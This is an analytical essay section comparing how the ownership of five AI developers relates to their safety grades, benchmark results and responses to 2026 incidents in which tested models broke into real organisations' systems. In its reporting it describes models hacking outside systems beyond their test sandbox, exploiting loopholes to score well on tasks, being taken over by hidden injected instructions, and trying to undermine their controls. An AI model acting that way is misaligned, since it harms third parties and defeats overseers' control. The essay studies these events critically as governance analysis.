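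There is no public record of the trust ever blocking a decision or removing a director. By contrast, the chairman of OpenAI's safety committee testified under oath that the committee twice formally asked for a delay. Anthropic's trustees may have changed decisions privately, or they may never have disagreed with the founders about anything important.

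## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and how developers with different owners compare

A charity appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. Three of their main competitors, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have no such body. If ownership form affects how developers handle danger, these three should have behaved differently from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, when models from several developers broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

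### Three developers under founders' control

Google bought DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI, and they spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure similar to a nonprofit's. According to the Wall Street Journal, the talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI team to form Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary shareholder company, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have about half the votes because their shares carry ten votes each.

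Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way. He owns roughly 13% of the company but has about 60% of the votes. If delaying a model reduced Meta's value by $10 billion, he would lose about $1.3 billion on paper, around nine times as much as each of Anthropic's founders would lose from a similar fall. But the other shareholders couldn't vote him out for it, so Meta can wait as long as he is willing to.

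Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023 and registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a form much like Anthropic's. xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025, which suggests that the status had made little visible difference. But xAI had the status for only about a year, so there is little evidence for comparing its decisions before and after. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and Musk holds most of the votes there too.

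Outside investors therefore can't easily replace the directors at any of the five developers. The studies of hospitals and savings banks compared nonprofits and mutuals with companies that often had to please their shareholders. This section instead compares two developers that answer, at least formally, to a charity or trust with three whose founders answer to almost nobody.

### Grades for safety policies

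The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers, including these five. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered public documents, test results and companies' answers to a questionnaire, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades. An A counts as 4 points, a C as 2 and an F as 0.

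| Developer | Who has control | Overall grade and score | Governance grade | Average of the other five grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and founders | C+ (2.66) | B | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | Charity | C (2.28) | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | C (2.01) | C− | 2.0 |
| Meta | Founder | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 1.0 |
| xAI | Founder, through SpaceX | F (0.65) | F | 0.5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest, as expected if ownership matters. But one of the governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, so a developer gets credit for having a charity or trust even if the charity or trust doesn't change any decisions. The last column, which leaves out the governance grade, is approximate because it uses letter grades instead of the experts' exact scores. The order there is the same, but Google DeepMind is almost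 level with OpenAI.

A company can also raise its grade by publishing more. Companies score higher on one indicator if they answer the institute's own questionnaire, and on another if they endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. xAI, which for the first time didn't return the questionnaire, fell from fourth place to seventh. Part of the fall may reflect less disclosure, although the institute also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

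The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. But a company's written policies may not reflect what it does. The institute thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By then, models from at least one of these developers had broken into outside systems, but the public didn't know, so the experts graded every developer's risk assessment without that information. They gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each.

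One of the index's findings supports the view that ownership doesn't matter. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and neither OpenAI's charity nor Anthropic's trust prevented this. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the retreat as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have replaced them with their own.

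### Tests of how models behave

The AI safety company Gray Swan tests models instead of grading policies. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the results. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

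The results depend on the test and the model, so they are weaker evidence that ownership matters than they first appear. On another benchmark, which measures how often an attacker can take over a model by hiding instructions in material it reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Comparing Gemini 3.8 Flash with OpenAI's most capable model is also not quite fair, because Flash is one of Google's lighter models. The published coverage gives no results for Meta.

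Gray Swan also has a conflict of interest, because its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

A well-written policy is less likely to raise a developer's scores on these tests than its score on the index. But a developer can train a model to do well on known benchmarks, and benchmark results can't show whether anyone at the company would delay a profitable release.

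### One tester and four developers

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. In 2026 some of its test environments had internet access when they should have been isolated, so models meant to attack fictional companies entered the systems of real ones. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all part of this problem, and that Irregular told the developers about it in late July.

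If the tester's set-up was at fault, the incidents themselves are weak evidence about the developers' owners. But four developers received the same kind of bad news at about the same time, so their responses are easier to compare than most of their decisions.

| Developer | When it told the public | What it halted | Releases delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, six days after finding its cases | Cyber-security tests, and some riskier training for several weeks | None announced |
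| OpenAI | 4 August, about a week after Irregular's warning | Some training for two weeks in August, and more in September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Meta | 5 August, on the day of a press report | Nothing announced | Delayed a Muse model |
| Google | 18 September, after a press report | Nothing announced | None announced |
| xAI | No known case | Nothing announced | None announced |

Anthropic and Google are the best pair to compare, because each company's models entered three organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber-security tests that day, before it had confirmed any cases. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs.

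Google knew by the end of July as well, and made sure the three affected companies knew. It told the public only after the Wall Street Journal found out. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google thought it didn't need to disclose the incidents because its model had done no damage. Google says the model stopped by itself in all three cases.

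This difference supports the view that ownership matters, but Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be open. It presents itself to customers as a careful developer, and OpenAI's more serious breach of Hugging Face was already in the news. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it had less to gain from an admission about Gemini.

Meta and OpenAI disclosed their incidents a day apart. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta confirmed its case after The Information had written about it, so Meta gets less credit for speed than the date suggests. OpenAI was also under some pressure, because Anthropic had named Irregular five days earlier and reporters knew to ask about Irregular's other clients. But OpenAI also disclosed a separate incident from tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, which had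 deliberately given the models internet access.

The halts are harder to compare, because the developers were reacting to more than Irregular's mistake. OpenAI's halt followed the Hugging Face breach, in which its models exploited a previously unknown flaw. ComplexDiscovery warns against treating the summer's incidents as one escape repeated, since they involved different failures. A developer with a worse incident should pause for longer, regardless of who owns it.

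Release delays don't follow ownership. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Meta made that decision on its founder's authority, while OpenAI delayed a release under a charity's control. Neither company has said how much its delay cost. Muse Spark 1.1, the model in Meta's incident, was already on the market when the company disclosed the incident.

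xAI's clean record may mean that its models never entered anyone's systems, or that Irregular didn't test them in the same way, or that nobody has disclosed a case. The Record points out that Irregular has never given a total number of incidents and has used phrases such as "a handful" instead.

### Assessors inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let in the outside evaluators they promised in September 2026, but on different terms.

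On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information from METR's reports, but it can't block the findings, and METR can publicly object to the removals. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, needs the company's permission to publish.

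OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

- METR will examine whether models behave as intended and how well OpenAI monitors them, concentrating on the company's largest training run of its kind.
- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
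- Goodfire will study models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its role is partly that of a supplier.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo, to protect trade secrets for example, and can choose which employees Apollo talks to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is more positive about the choice of assessors and the value of their work, but also thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

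These limits could hide the information that matters. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Readers should therefore be able to learn roughly what Apollo couldn't examine, though not what it contained.

More time on site should also help. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers had only six days, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

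So far, Anthropic has given one team deeper access, while OpenAI has given more teams narrower access. Control by a charity hasn't made OpenAI more open than Anthropic. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord in which companies pledged to use outside evaluators or auditors, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes. None of the three appears to have given an outside team access comparable to METR's at Anthropic yet. People who think ownership matters would also predict this difference, but it may disappear once the three carry out their pledges.

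### What each view predicted

If a charity or trust makes a developer more careful, OpenAI and Anthropic should have disclosed their incidents first, and should have halted more work and delayed more releases than the others. There should also be some sign that OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust overruled managers who wanted to carry on. If ownership makes no difference, the responses should have depended on how serious each incident was and how much outsiders knew about it, and developers with similar owners should have differed from each other about as much as they differed from the rest.

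The first view fit what happened better on disclosure, halts and outside access, while the second fit better on release delays and the weakened pledges to pause. Meta and Google, both under their founders' control, also told the public six weeks apart, a much larger gap than the one between Meta and OpenAI. Nobody has shown that the committee or the trust overruled a manager in any of these decisions.

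Five developers are too few to rule out chance. If the four developers in Irregular's tests had disclosed in random order, Anthropic and OpenAI would have been the first two one time in six. In a random ranking of all five developers, they would take the top two places one time in ten, so even a perfect split between these two and the other three could not pass the usual 5% significance test.

Founders also chose these structures, so any difference may come from the founders rather than the legal form. DeepMind's case partly separates these explanations, because its founders wanted independent governance and didn't get it. Google DeepMind should resemble Anthropic and OpenAI if founders' concerns explain the difference, and be more like Meta if legal form does. Its safety index score is closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's, which supports the first explanation, but Google was slower than Meta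 on disclosure, which supports the second. The results may differ because DeepMind's staff have more influence over safety policies than over what Google tells the press. One of Google's own security executives gave its statement about the incidents.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Giving up a customer is better evidence of restraint than publishing a policy. But Anthropic's founders may have refused for their own reasons, and the trust isn't known to have played any part. All five developers, including Anthropic, have sought defence partnerships, and the institute's experts criticised some of Anthropic's.

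Outside pressure probably made the five developers more alike. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that they pause development. The US government had already ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model days after its release in June, and later put similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. The incidents were a poor test of the theory that nonprofits protect quality outsiders cannot see, because officials, customers and journalists were watching.

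Decisions that developers made before the public was watching are more useful for that purpose. In mid-September OpenAI described six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models. According to Financial Express, it had discovered the earliest on 16 April and the latest on 9 August, so disclosure took between about five weeks and five months. OpenAI had planned to publish such cases in occasional batches, and only then promised to publish them faster. Its charity was in control throughout, but that didn't lead to prompt disclosure. The other developers may have similar cases that they haven't published.

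In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that he said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If he proves this, it will be hard to argue that charity control made OpenAI careful. But without a similar count for Google, Meta and xAI, even 80 proven incidents wouldn't show whether OpenAI was less careful than they were.
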